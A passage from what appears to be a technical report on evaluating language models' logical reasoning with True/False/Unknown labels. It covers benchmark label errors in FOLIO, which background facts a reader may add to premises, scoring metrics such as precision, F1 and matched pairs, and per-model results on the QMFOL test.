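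Some of the 24 labels that Zhang and colleagues call wrong are plainly wrong. One story has the premises that Michael Crichton directed the 1973 film *Westworld* and that the film is about robots, yet "Michael Crichton has directed a film about robots" is labeled Unknown. Other labels depend on how one reads the premises. For example, the premises are that Fort Carillon was in New France and that New France is not in Europe, and the conclusion is that the fort was in Europe. Zhang and colleagues want False instead of Unknown, which is correct only if "not in Europe" means that no part of New France was in Europe. If it means only that New France was not wholly in Europe, the fort could still have been in Europe, just as Moscow is in Europe although Russia is not wholly in Europe. Nearly everyone would choose the first reading, but a translator can easily leave that meaning out of the formula.

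The exclusions made a large difference to the scores. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before answering, it scored 84.46% on the 534 items (451 correct) and 95.00% on the remaining 460 (437 correct). If both scores come from the same set of answers, GPT-4 agreed with FOLIO on only 14 of the 74 excluded items, or 19%, when random guessing would give about 33%. Bad labels would explain this, but it could also happen with good labels if the reviewers mostly looked for faults in items that the models had missed.

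### Facts that contradict the premises

The Dickinson item has three further premises that cause trouble for anyone who wants to add facts to it. The premises are that Dickinson sat in the House of Commons, that he supported a political group called the Portland Whigs, and that people who supported the Portland Whigs did not get a seat in Parliament.

FOLIO has one item with the conclusion that Dickinson sat in the House of Commons and another with the conclusion that he did not get a seat in Parliament. Both have the label True. For a strict reader there is nothing wrong with this, since no premise connects the House of Commons with Parliament. An ordinary reader knows that the House of Commons is part of Parliament, and will add:

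∀x (SatInCommons(x) → SeatInParliament(x))

Now the premises entail both that Dickinson had a seat in Parliament and that he did not. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. To prove this, let S be "Dickinson had a seat in Parliament" and let C be any statement.

1. S follows from his sitting in the House of Commons and the added fact.
2. ¬S follows from his support for the Portland Whigs.
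3. S ∨ C follows from line 1, because "S or C" is true whenever S is.
4. C follows from lines 2 and 3, because one of S and C is true and it isn't S.

C could be "Westminster School is in the United Kingdom" or "Westminster School is in Philadelphia". So a reader who adds every well-known fact about this item gets both True and False as labels for the conclusion about the two schools.

People instead notice the clash, decide that one of the premises must be mistaken, and reason from the others. Here they would probably give up the claim about supporters of the Portland Whigs. This is sensible but hard to score, because two sensible readers may give up different premises and reach different answers.

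Zhang and colleagues excluded both items, 640 and 643, because of the contradiction, and item 641 as ambiguous. Judging by its number, item 641 seems to belong to the same story and may be the conclusion about the two schools, but they don't print its text. Item 642 is not on any of their lists. If it has the same premises, it has the same contradiction, and they should have removed it too.

Outside facts about Dickinson are also risky to use. Westminster School's archive entry *Dickinson, William, 1771-1837* describes a former pupil who went to Oxford and became a member of Parliament in 1796, as had his father, also named William Dickinson. FOLIO's Dickinson went to Edinburgh, so he may be a different person. A reader who took them for the same person would start to doubt a premise she was supposed to accept.

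### Where word meaning ends

One possible compromise is to limit K to what people must know to understand the words. As a rough test, a fact stays out of K if someone could understand every word in the item and still doubt it. Nobody who understands "born" thinks a person can be born in both 1950 and 1982, so K would rule that out. K would not include the location of Westminster School, because plenty of people understand a sentence about the school without knowing where it is.

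The compromise fits the definition of entailment fairly well, because only consistent situations count. If "born" keeps its ordinary meaning, a situation where Hadid has two birth years isn't consistent, so it can't be a counterexample. On this view, the Unknown label for the Hadid item comes from a translation error, because the formula left out part of the meaning of "born". A strict reader could accept this correction without changing their position.

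Other cases are harder to classify as facts about meaning or facts about the world. A person can follow a news story about the House of Commons without knowing that it is part of Parliament, but a dictionary would mention Parliament in its definition. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there is a sharp line between the two kinds of fact, but test makers still have to classify each item as one or the other.

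The Mersenne-number item from Zheng and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking answered True instead of Unknown, because Mersenne numbers are odd and the premise makes every natural number a multiple of 2. Under the compromise, the model was allowed to use the fact that Mersenne numbers are odd, since it is true by definition.

However, the compromise also allows the definitions of "natural number" and "multiple of 2", which make the premise impossible, since 3 is a natural number but not a multiple of 2. The premises are then contradictory, so any conclusion follows from them. The answer is therefore Unknown if the reader uses no definitions, and the item has no sensible answer if she uses all of them. To get only True, she has to apply the definition of a Mersenne number while ignoring that of a natural number, which is more or less what DeepSeek did. Its answer was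 wrong under any rule it could have applied consistently, but a test of whether models keep to the premises needs better items.

The choice of K changes the answers to the four items as follows:

| What a reader may add | Hadid was born in 1982 | Shahn was born in Greece | Both of Dickinson's schools were in the UK | No natural number is a Mersenne number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
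| Word meanings | False | Unknown | Unknown | Contradiction |
| Word meanings and well-known facts | False | False | Contradiction | Contradiction |

In the middle row, the link between the House of Commons and Parliament counts as a fact about the world. If it is instead part of the meaning of "House of Commons", the Dickinson premises contradict each other in that row as well.

### The case for using what one knows

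Most arguments outside logic exercises leave some part unstated. Such arguments are called enthymemes. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example "You should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain." The missing premise is that if the report predicts rain, you should take an umbrella. People rarely state this premise, and a listener who answered "Unknown" because it was missing would be unhelpful.

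This seems to me the best argument on the ordinary reader's side,

 and it applies to nearly everything people read. Its weakness is that the same repair works on any argument whatsoever. To get from the weather report to "you should sell your car", it is enough to add "if the report predicts rain, you should sell your car". An argument that becomes valid after a repair is only as good as the added premise. Feng and Hunter's own method shows how easily a language model produces such premises. They ask it for one chain of statements that leads from the premise to the claim, and for another that starts from the same premise and leads somewhere neutral or contradictory.

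*RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2025) makes a different case for using knowledge. One of its items has two premises, that Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and that Anne is not in Sweden. The conclusion that Anne is in Stockholm follows by the valid form "P or Q; not Q; therefore P". But people who know that Stockholm is in Sweden generally refuse to draw this conclusion, because it conflicts with the second premise. If Germany replaces Sweden, the form is the same and people readily accept the conclusion.

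Chan and colleagues made 12,800 items of the first kind and paired each with one of the second kind. A program filled in templates with 183 pairs of countries and capitals, and with 91 pairs such as "brass instrument" and "trumpet". A model gets credit for a pair only if it rejects the conclusion about Sweden and accepts the one about Germany, so guessing scores 25% and always answering "yes" scores zero. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o. Most had mediocre accuracy and tended to apply the logical rules too rigidly.

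The result is a problem for anyone who wants models to reason like people, but it has little bearing on the Westminster School item. The premises are S ∨ W and ¬W, where S is "Anne is in Stockholm" and W is "Anne is in Sweden", and the well-known fact is S → W. From ¬W and S → W we get ¬S, which together with ¬W contradicts S ∨ W. The fact about Stockholm therefore shows that the premises can't both be true, rather than filling a gap in the argument. In classical logic, the conclusion still follows if we add this fact, because everything follows from a contradiction.

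A strict reader can therefore agree that a good reasoner should notice the clash and still insist that nobody may add the location of Westminster School as a premise. The best reply to the Stockholm item would be that its premises conflict, but the models could only accept or reject the conclusion. A label like LogicNLI's Paradox would have let them give that reply.

### Filling the gaps automatically

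*Open-World LLM Logical Reasoning* (Mo, Zhou and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents OpenIKLR, a system that looks for missing premises. It translates a question into formulas and runs a theorem prover. If the prover can't derive the conclusion, a language model suggests a small set of extra premises, and the prover tries again. Once the proof works, the language model checks whether the extra premises are true.

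Suppose the premise is that a nail is made of iron, and the question is whether the nail conducts electricity. The model first generates the premise that iron conducts electricity. The prover still fails, because no premise links the conductivity of iron to that of the nail. The model then adds that things conduct electricity if they are made of a material that does, and the prover succeeds.

Mo and colleagues call a question "closed-world" if it states every premise it needs and "open-world" if some are missing, which is not the usual sense of the terms. They treat the missing premises as gaps to fill rather than as a reason to answer Unknown.

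To test the system, they took items from existing tests, including one called Multi-LogiEval, and removed premises that GPT-4.1 judged to be common knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, compared with the same models when they simply wrote out their reasoning:

| Model | Share of items with premises removed | Written reasoning | OpenIKLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 52.79 | 66.95 |
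| GPT-5 | 50% | 65.14 | 72.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 50.64 | 68.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 60.43 | 72.71 |

These are large improvements, but the scoring treats well-known facts as premises, as an ordinary reader would. The expected answer is evidently the one the item had before premises were removed. LINC, an older system that translates the text and leaves the answer to a prover, scored only 15.02% with GPT-5 on the set where 90% of the items had lost premises. Mo and colleagues explain that systems of this type lack the premises for a proof and often return "Unknown" or "False". Under FOLIO's rule, many of those "Unknown" answers would be correct.

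The system also has a bias towards finding support, because it asks the language model only for premises that would make the conclusion true, not for ones that would make it false. The truth check is supposed to compensate for this, and in the first round it rejected 79.95% of the suggestions that had passed the prover. But the check is lenient, because a statement can pass "even if the statement allows for exceptions", while the prover treats it as a rule without exceptions.

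In one worked example from the instructions, a premise is that any show that gives out roses is an episode of *The Bachelor*, an American dating show. The conclusion is that if *Breaking Bad* gives out roses, it airs on Monday at 8 pm. The suggested missing premise is that all episodes of *The Bachelor* air on Monday at 8 pm. The proof would fail if the premise were only that they usually air then.

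When the search fails, OpenIKLR answers False if the prover accepted the suggested premises in at least three of the four rounds but the truth check rejected them every time. For example, FOLIO has a question about whether Joey is a wild turkey, but no premise mentions him. The model can suggest premises that would prove he is, but presumably none that it could confirm, so the system may well answer False when the right answer is Unknown. This rule is the closed-world assumption in the usual sense, since it treats a statement as false when no support for it is found.

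Gap-filling can still be useful. Mo and colleagues also tried it on questions about US law, where GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63.60% to 66.72%. Someone who asks how the law applies to a case wants the answer to take account of statutes that the case description doesn't quote. The strict reader's argument is strongest when someone needs to know what a particular document establishes. When the tenant asks whether her lease allows a dog, for example, a premise about leases in general may mislead her if she can't tell that the model added it.

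### Would an instruction settle it?

If the two sides are answering different questions, the obvious remedy is to tell the model which one to answer. Zhang and colleagues instruct the model in their prompts to reason directly from the premises and not to introduce "unsourced common knowledge". With that instruction, Unknown is clearly the right answer about Dickinson's schools and Shahn's birthplace. An answer of True or False is unsupported, even if the fact behind it is correct. Without the instruction, a model that answers True about the schools may have read the question as Manning would, so marking it wrong partly measures whether it guessed which question was meant.

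The instruction to keep to the premises doesn't help with the Hadid item. People have to use the meanings of words to read a premise, so they would probably still say that a woman born in 1950 was not born in 1982. The instruction doesn't help with Fort Carillon either, because the disagreement there is about what the premise "New France is not in Europe" means. It also can't fix items like the one about the Warriors, where the label depends on something the writer forgot to include.

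On the Stockholm item, a model told to use only the premises has to accept that Anne is in Stockholm. Chan and colleagues count that answer as too rigid, so the same reply is correct on one test but wrong on the other.

Test makers can also add the missing fact to the premises, as FOLIO's reviewers did with the rule about places, but then the item no longer tests whether a model detects a missing premise. They can drop every item on which strict and ordinary readers disagree, but those are the items on which a model is most likely to rely on world knowledge. Or they can ask both whether the premises establish the conclusion and whether the conclusion is true. For Dickinson's schools, the answers are "no" and "almost certainly yes". A model that gives both answers has separated what the text establishes from world knowledge, and neither a strict nor an ordinary reader would have reason to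 mark it wrong.

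## How should answers be scored when "Unknown" is one of the choices?

Once the test makers have decided which facts count as premises, each item has one correct label, and a model can give any of three answers. A table with nine cells shows how often each answer goes with each label, and all the usual scores are calculated from it.

Zheng and colleagues gave the 2,880 QMFOL items to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its reasoning mode turned off. They published the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

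| Correct label | Answered True | Answered False | Answered Unknown | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 740 | 2 | 218 | 960 |
| False | 4 | 114 | 842 | 960 |
| Unknown | 73 | 4 | 883 | 960 |
| **Answers given** | 817 | 120 | 1,943 | 2,880 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are correct, here (740 + 114 + 883) / 2,880 = 60.3%. The other scores apply to one label at a time. For Unknown, they are:

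- **Recall**, the share of Unknown items that the model answered Unknown: 883 / 960 = 92.0%.
- **Precision**, the share of the model's Unknown answers that were correct: 883 / 1,943 = 45.4%.
- **F1**, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 60.8%. It is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be.

The same formulas give an F1 of 83.3% for True and 21.1% for False. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the three F1 scores, which is 55.1% here.

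High recall on Unknown items doesn't by itself show that a model can detect a missing premise, because the model may also answer Unknown on other items. GPT-5.4 had a recall of 92.0%, but it also answered Unknown on 87.7% of the False items and 22.7% of the True ones, so more than half of its Unknown answers were wrong. Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning on, had almost the same recall, 92.1%, and an F1 of 89.0%.

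A program that always answers "Unknown" gets 100% recall, 33.3% precision and 50% F1 on that label, which is only 11 points below GPT-5.4's F1. Its macro-F1 is much lower, at 16.7%, because it scores zero on the other two labels.

### Two error rates

The two errors this report is about can be read off the same table:

- The **unsupported-answer rate** is the share of Unknown items that the model answered True or False. For GPT-5.4 it is 77 / 960 = 8.0%.
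- The **unwarranted-Unknown rate** is the share of True and False items that the model answered Unknown. For GPT-5.4 it is 1,060 / 1,920 = 55.2%.

The only other possible error is to swap True and False, which GPT-5.4 did six times.

The two rates should be read together, because a model can lower either one just by changing how often it answers Unknown. Suppose a model ignores the premises and answers Unknown at random with probability q. On average, its unsupported-answer rate is 1 − q and its unwarranted-Unknown rate is q, so the two add up to 100% whatever q is. A sum well below 100%, such as GPT-5.4's 63%, is therefore a sign that the model can tell Unknown items from the rest.

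Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 204 FOLIO items written as formulas and did not let it write out any reasoning. Its unsupported-answer rate was 19% and its unwarranted-Unknown rate was 73%. The sum of 92% is not much better than random, though the first rate alone might suggest caution.

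One way to get a single score is to take the harmonic mean of recall on Unknown items and recall on all other items, as *RevisitQA* (2026) does for questions about short videos. A model that always answers Unknown gets zero, as does a model that never answers Unknown. GPT-5.4 would get 60%. But a model that answers Unknown too rarely can get the same score as one that answers it too often.

In *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL*, He, Rong and colleagues (2025) use only True or False items in their test, LogicTree, and treat a reply of "Unknown" as no answer. They argue that a third label often inflates accuracy because models can fall back on it. This is a fair objection to plain accuracy, but reporting both error rates also addresses it, and a test without Unknown items can't detect unsupported answers.

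### How the mix of labels changes the score

Accuracy is the average of the three recalls, weighted by how common each label is. GPT-5.4's recalls were 77.1% on True, 11.9% on False and 92.0% on Unknown. With the same recalls, its accuracy would have been 68% if half the items had been Unknown and 49% if a tenth had been, with the rest split evenly between True and False. Precision depends even more on the mix of labels. For Unknown, it would have been 62% in the first case and 16% in the second, while the two error rates would have been the same in both.

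When Unknown items are rare, overall accuracy barely reflects how a model handles them. *SanSi* (2026) tests a small model on 10,027 items, of which only 382 have no answer. The model declines to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. Moving this threshold changed overall accuracy by at most 0.7 points, but had a larger effect on how often the model gave a definite answer when none was correct.

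High recall is also easy to misread when a label is rare. In *PeerQA* (2025), a set of questions about scientific papers, 112 of 495 questions are unanswerable. In one setting, a version of Llama 3 recognized 88% of these, but its precision was 26%. Its F1 was 40%, compared with 37% for calling every question unanswerable.

### Scoring by matched pairs

Another approach is to test each conclusion with and without the premise that settles it, and to give credit only if the model answers both versions correctly. If the correct answers are True and Unknown, a model that always gives one of them gets half the items right but no pairs. *MuSiQue* (2021) used a similar rule for questions about several paragraphs, giving a model no points for a pair if it misjudged whether the paragraphs in either version were sufficient to answer the question.

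Accuracy only loosely limits the pair score. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) derives the limits. If a model has accuracy A on the individual items, its pair score is at most A, because each successful pair requires two correct answers. It is at least 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative), because each wrong answer can make only one pair fail. A model with 75% accuracy can therefore have a pair score anywhere from 50% to 75%.

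The gap can be large. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 who was in front of whom in a line of 1,024 people, then asked again with some of the premises reworded. It got 77.5% of the original questions right, but got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. These pairs tested wording, so both versions had the same answer.

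Reports of a pair score should still include the two error rates, because models with similar pair scores can make opposite errors. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, tested 39 models on questions with and without the text needed to answer them. Llama-3.1-8B correctly chose whether to answer or decline both versions of a question in 45% of the pairs, and Olmo-3-7B did so in 42%. Llama answered 49% of the questions that lacked the necessary text and declined 9% of those that had it, while Olmo answered 12% and declined 48%.

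The pairs also need to include False items, because a test with only True–Unknown pairs would miss GPT-5.4's main weakness. If QMFOL's items formed matched pairs and GPT-5.4 kept the same recalls, then by the same reasoning as Johnson and Marasović's, it would get at least 69% of the True–Unknown pairs right but at most 12% of the False–Unknown pairs.

Deleting a premise can leave clues, such as the shorter texts described earlier. In *ChainCheck*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how strong these clues are by using only surface features, such as length and shared words, to tell intact sets of passages from sets with a passage removed. Their classifier ranked the two correctly about 92% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When they instead broke the chain of reasoning by swapping a name, the figure fell to 57%. But the swap left a different clue in the wording. On another dataset,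 a language model could pick out the altered version almost every time just by rating how probable each passage's wording was.

Their remedy is to add a third version, edited without changing the correct answer. For the Dickinson item, a tester could delete the premise that he supported the Portland Whigs and check that the model's answer about the schools stays the same, which would catch a model that changes its answer after any deletion.

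### The negation check

Testers can also ask about a conclusion and its negation with the same premises. If the premises are consistent, the definitions of the labels allow only three combinations:

| Label of C | Label of ¬C |
|---|---|
| True | False |
| False | True |
| Unknown | Unknown |

Each of the other six combinations contains at least one wrong answer, and the tester can see this without knowing the correct label. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies the same idea to yes-or-no claims by counting how often two models both accept a claim and its opposite.

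QMFOL nearly runs this check, though not by design. It makes False items by negating the conclusions of True items. In the bakery example, "if it is dark, it is salted or seeded" becomes "it is dark, and it is neither salted nor seeded". A model that handled negation correctly should have about the same recall on both labels. GPT-5.4's recall was 77.1% on True items and 11.9% on False items, so it often recognized that a conclusion follows but rarely that the negated conclusion is ruled out.

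Passing the check is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model that always answers Unknown passes every time. The same is true of a broader check that Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) used in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They asked several questions about one set of premises and used a solver to test whether the answers were consistent with each other. An answer of Unknown adds no constraint, so it can never cause a contradiction. They therefore also checked that the share of Unknown answers had not risen when consistency improved.

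Testers can also easily get the negation wrong in English. The negation of "both schools were in the United Kingdom" is "at least one of them was not". If a tester writes "neither school was in the United Kingdom" instead, the correct label is False, because the University of Edinburgh is there. The correct label for the original is still Unknown, so a model that answered both questions correctly would fail the check. Huang and colleagues avoided this by using formulas and putting "NOT:" in front of them, so their results may not apply to ordinary sentences.

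### Prompts and parsing

A tester has to tell the model what Unknown means. Huang and colleagues define all three labels by entailment, forbid outside knowledge, and tell the model not to answer Unknown just because it is unsure of its own reasoning. If a prompt doesn't forbid outside knowledge, a model can be marked wrong for reading the question as an ordinary reader would.

Small differences in an instruction's wording can change what it asks. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares two instructions for multiple-choice questions, "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" and "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." Only the first is about the model's confidence, while the second is about the question itself. In a three-label test, "answer Unknown if you are unsure" also wrongly depends on confidence. It gives a model no reason to answer Unknown when it is certain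 that the premises don't settle the matter, but does give it a reason when it has lost track of a long proof.

A model may not follow even a good definition of Unknown. With Huang and colleagues' prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered Unknown on 75.5% of the items, although that was correct for only about a third of them. Both error rates also change depending on whether the prompt lists an option such as Unknown, so *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) argues that any abstention rate needs to be reported with the format that produced it.

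Next, the scorer must turn the reply into a label. This is simple if the model returns one word in a fixed format, as Huang and colleagues required, but harder if it replies in free text. "No, that doesn't follow" could mean False or Unknown, and a program that searches for the word "true" will find it in "we can't tell whether this is true".

Some replies don't fit any of the three labels. A model might answer "True, assuming this is the Westminster School in London", or ask where the school is. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) sorts replies to problems with missing premises into five types, which distinguish assumptions the model states from those it makes silently. A stated assumption is much better for the reader. But with only three labels, a scorer has to mark the reply that states its assumption as True, which is wrong because the correct label is Unknown, or make an exception for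 it.

The way testers score hedged replies can determine whether a system appears to do well or badly. *MARO* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, and one system hedged on nine of the ten unanswerable questions. It did almost perfectly if a hedge counts as declining to answer, and very badly if a hedge counts as an answer. Testers often ask another language model to sort such replies, but they still have to decide how to count hedges when they write that model's instructions.

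Scoring also needs a rule for replies that can't be parsed. Jiang and Zhai count them as wrong for accuracy but leave them out of the pair scores. Treating them as Unknown would be a mistake, because a model that produced only gibberish would then have perfect recall on Unknown items.

### Repeated answers and small samples

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different labels. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Zheng and colleagues took one reply per item at temperature 1 for several of their models. Huang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which should remove nearly all the randomness, but one of their printed examples seems to show GPT-5.2 answering False in one run and Unknown in another for the conclusion that the Picuris Mountains are in Texas.

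An evaluation can sample several replies to each item and score the most common label, as Salla and colleagues do for one of their comparisons. If a model answers Unknown 60% of the time and True otherwise on an item whose correct answer is Unknown, it earns 60% of the credit on average when single replies are scored. With a majority vote over five replies it earns 68%, and with enough replies it earns nearly all of it. If it answers Unknown only 40% of the time, voting pushes its score towards zero instead. Scoring single replies is therefore better for estimating what a user will see, while voting is better for finding which answer the model leans towards.

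Sampling more replies doesn't make up for having too few items. Only 69 of the 204 FOLIO items that Huang and colleagues used are Unknown. GPT-5.2 gave unsupported answers on 8 of them (12%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 (19%). The usual 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 21% and 11% to 30%, so the difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4's rate of 8.0% on 960 QMFOL items has a margin of less than two percentage points either way.

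FOLIO's items are also not independent, since each story has about three conclusions and a model that misreads a premise may get all of them wrong. *RevisitQA* calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related questions. Huang and colleagues resampled single items, so their intervals are probably a little too narrow.

### What the label leaves out

The label alone doesn't show whether a model used an outside fact. A model that answers True about Dickinson's schools may have misread the location of Edinburgh as applying to both schools, and a correct True on another item may come from memory.

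Zhang, Peng and colleagues test for outside knowledge by counting how often a model answers correctly when the supporting text is missing. They call this leakage. This measure works reasonably well for open questions, where a model is unlikely to guess the right name or date. It works less well when the only choices are True and False, because a guess will match the facts about half the time.

The more direct method is to read the model's written reasoning and check whether each step is a premise, follows from earlier steps, or comes from somewhere else. If removing the outside steps breaks the argument, the answer depended on them. Zheng and colleagues read their models' explanations by hand, which is how they found that DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had used the definition of Mersenne numbers. They also found errors that involved no outside facts. For example, Qwen3-32B answered Unknown on a True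 item because it allowed for non-perishable food, although the premises entail that all the food is perishable.

Having a language model read thousands of explanations would save testers time, but there is reason to be careful. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes models that reject a proof because of a supposed error and then write the same proof with that supposed error in it.

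An easier option is to have the model list the premises it used. A prover can then test whether those premises entail the answer, and if they don't, something is missing from the list. One task at SemEval-2026, a yearly competition for language systems, scores the choice of premises against a fixed list. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports 16 mismatches in 190 items for one system, mostly where the premises overlapped and more than one selection was defensible. Running a prover on the model's own list avoids counting a defensible selection as a mismatch.

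Neither method can prove that a model used only the premises. It may base its answer on where Westminster School is, which it learned from its training data, and then write an explanation that never mentions London.

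## How often do models miss "Unknown" items?

On QMFOL, the 2,880-item test with the bakery-style rules, the best of eight model settings missed 1% of the Unknown items and the worst missed 33%. Zheng and colleagues ran the tests in early 2026. Six settings used a reasoning mode, in which the model wrote out long working before its reply. The other two were GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 with that mode off.

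The first three columns of figures below show how each model answered the 960 Unknown items, in percent. The last column gives the unwarranted-Unknown rate, calculated from the published answers to the 1,920 True and False items.

| Model | Answered Unknown (correct) | Answered True | Answered False | Unwarranted Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 99.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
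| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 92.1 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 92.0 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 55.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 83.2 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 76.6 | 11.7 | 11.8 | 19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6 | 11.0 | 14.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.2 | 14.4 | 18.4 | 24.6 |

The top two models missed 10 and 21 Unknown items, a gap too small to rank them by. Zheng and colleagues reuse the same logical structures across topics and distractor levels, so the 960 Unknown items seem to come from 48 structures, each in 20 versions. A model that has trouble with one structure can therefore miss many items at once.

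These two models differ in the kind of error they make. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 28 errors on the whole test, and 21 of them were unsupported answers. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning made 75 errors, including 10 unsupported answers and 61 unwarranted Unknowns. Someone who is mainly concerned about unsupported answers might prefer GPT-5.4, even though Gemini is more accurate overall.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 98.0% of the True items right, so it could usually tell when the premises prove a conclusion. It had more trouble distinguishing conclusions the premises rule out from those they leave open. It answered Unknown on 30.0% of the False items and False on 14.4% of the Unknown items.

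Zheng and colleagues describe the errors on Unknown items as roughly balanced between True and False. That fits DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off, but Qwen3.5-27B answered True on 67 Unknown items and False on 9, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off answered True on 73 and False on 4. Which wrong answer a model gives can hint at the cause. For example, reading a rule backwards leads to True, while treating whatever isn't proved as false leads to False. But a slip in a long chain of rules can lead to either answer.

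### Depth, distractors and topic

Zheng and colleagues varied the items' depth (the number of rules in the chain) and width (the number of "and" and "or" branches) from 5 to 20. From the easiest combination to the hardest, accuracy fell by about 9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly level. Even the hardest items average about 1,380 tokens (words or pieces of words), far below the input limit of any of these models.

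These figures cover all three labels together, as do the ones for distractors and topics. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for items with no distractor rules and with 20, and then for two of the four topics:

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors | University | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 98.1 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
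| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 87.8 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 68.1 | 54.7 | 61.3 | 62.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 89.8 | 96.7 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 66.1 | 79.7 | 67.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 76.6 | 84.7 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 60.1 |

A distractor rule shares properties with the real rules but changes no answers. The program makes some distractors by copying a real rule and swapping one property for a new one, and others by linking an existing property to as many as four new ones. Adding twenty distractors lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 26 points. They also made the text about 600 tokens longer, so Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler to the items without distractors to test whether length caused the drop. Qwen3-32B still scored 75.7%, only a point lower than without the filler, so most of the drop came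 from the content of the extra rules.

Distractors are probably hardest on Unknown items, because a solver has to check every rule, including the 20 irrelevant ones, before concluding that none helps. The published figures don't show whether this is true, because they don't split the distractor results by label.

Some wrong answers became correct when distractors were added. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning missed an item about animals that build nests, but got it right with five extra rules. Zheng and colleagues suggest that distractors can also stimulate deeper thinking. Chance is a simpler explanation. They took only one reply per item, at a temperature of 1, so a second reply to the original item might have been right.

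The topic comparison is the cleanest of the three because only the subject changes, for example from a loaf to a student or a natural number, while the logic and the correct label stay the same. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about the same on all four topics, but DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on scored 96.7% on university items and only 77.9% on mathematics items. It got 121 of the 720 mathematics items wrong even though it solved items with identical structure in the other three topics.

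Zheng and colleagues don't report errors by label within each topic, but their totals show that DeepSeek missed at least 57 of the 240 Unknown items in mathematics (24%). It made 159 errors in mathematics, and at most 102 of those could have been on True and False items, because it made only 102 errors on such items across all four topics. In the other three topics it made 104 errors on all labels combined, so it missed at most 14% of the Unknown items there.

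Zheng and colleagues found that the model's errors in mathematics tended to come from using mathematical facts outside the premises, as it did with the Mersenne numbers. Items whose properties weren't independent of each other may have contributed to the errors. But the two strongest models had little trouble with the same items, so the errors were avoidable.

### What reasoning at answer time changes

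GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each appear twice in the results, which makes it possible to see what reasoning does within one model family. These are the numbers of errors:

| | GPT-5.4, off | GPT-5.4, high | DeepSeek-V3.2, off | DeepSeek-V3.2, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown items answered True | 73 | 8 | 112 | 58 |
| Unknown items answered False | 4 | 2 | 113 | 103 |
| Unwarranted Unknowns | 1,060 | 61 | 365 | 49 |

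With reasoning on, accuracy on Unknown items rose by about 7 points in both families. This removed most of GPT-5.4's unsupported answers but fewer than a third of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek called undetermined conclusions True about half as often as before, but it still called them False almost as often.

Reasoning had a much larger effect on unwarranted Unknowns, which fell by 94% for GPT-5.4 and 87% for DeepSeek. Both kinds of error became rarer in both families, so reasoning made the models better at telling the labels apart and didn't just change how often they answered Unknown.

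DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote numbered steps in its reply even with its reasoning mode off, so the test compared some reasoning with a lot of reasoning. The effect of reasoning could be larger if the baseline were no reasoning at all.

The choice of model matters at least as much as the reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort did about as well on Unknown items as DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off, and Qwen3-32B did worse than either. The model that reasoned longest also did not get the best results. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning used about 2,700 tokens per item, compared with about 12,500 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15,000 for Qwen3.5-27B.

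### FOLIO, ProofWriter and ProverQA over time

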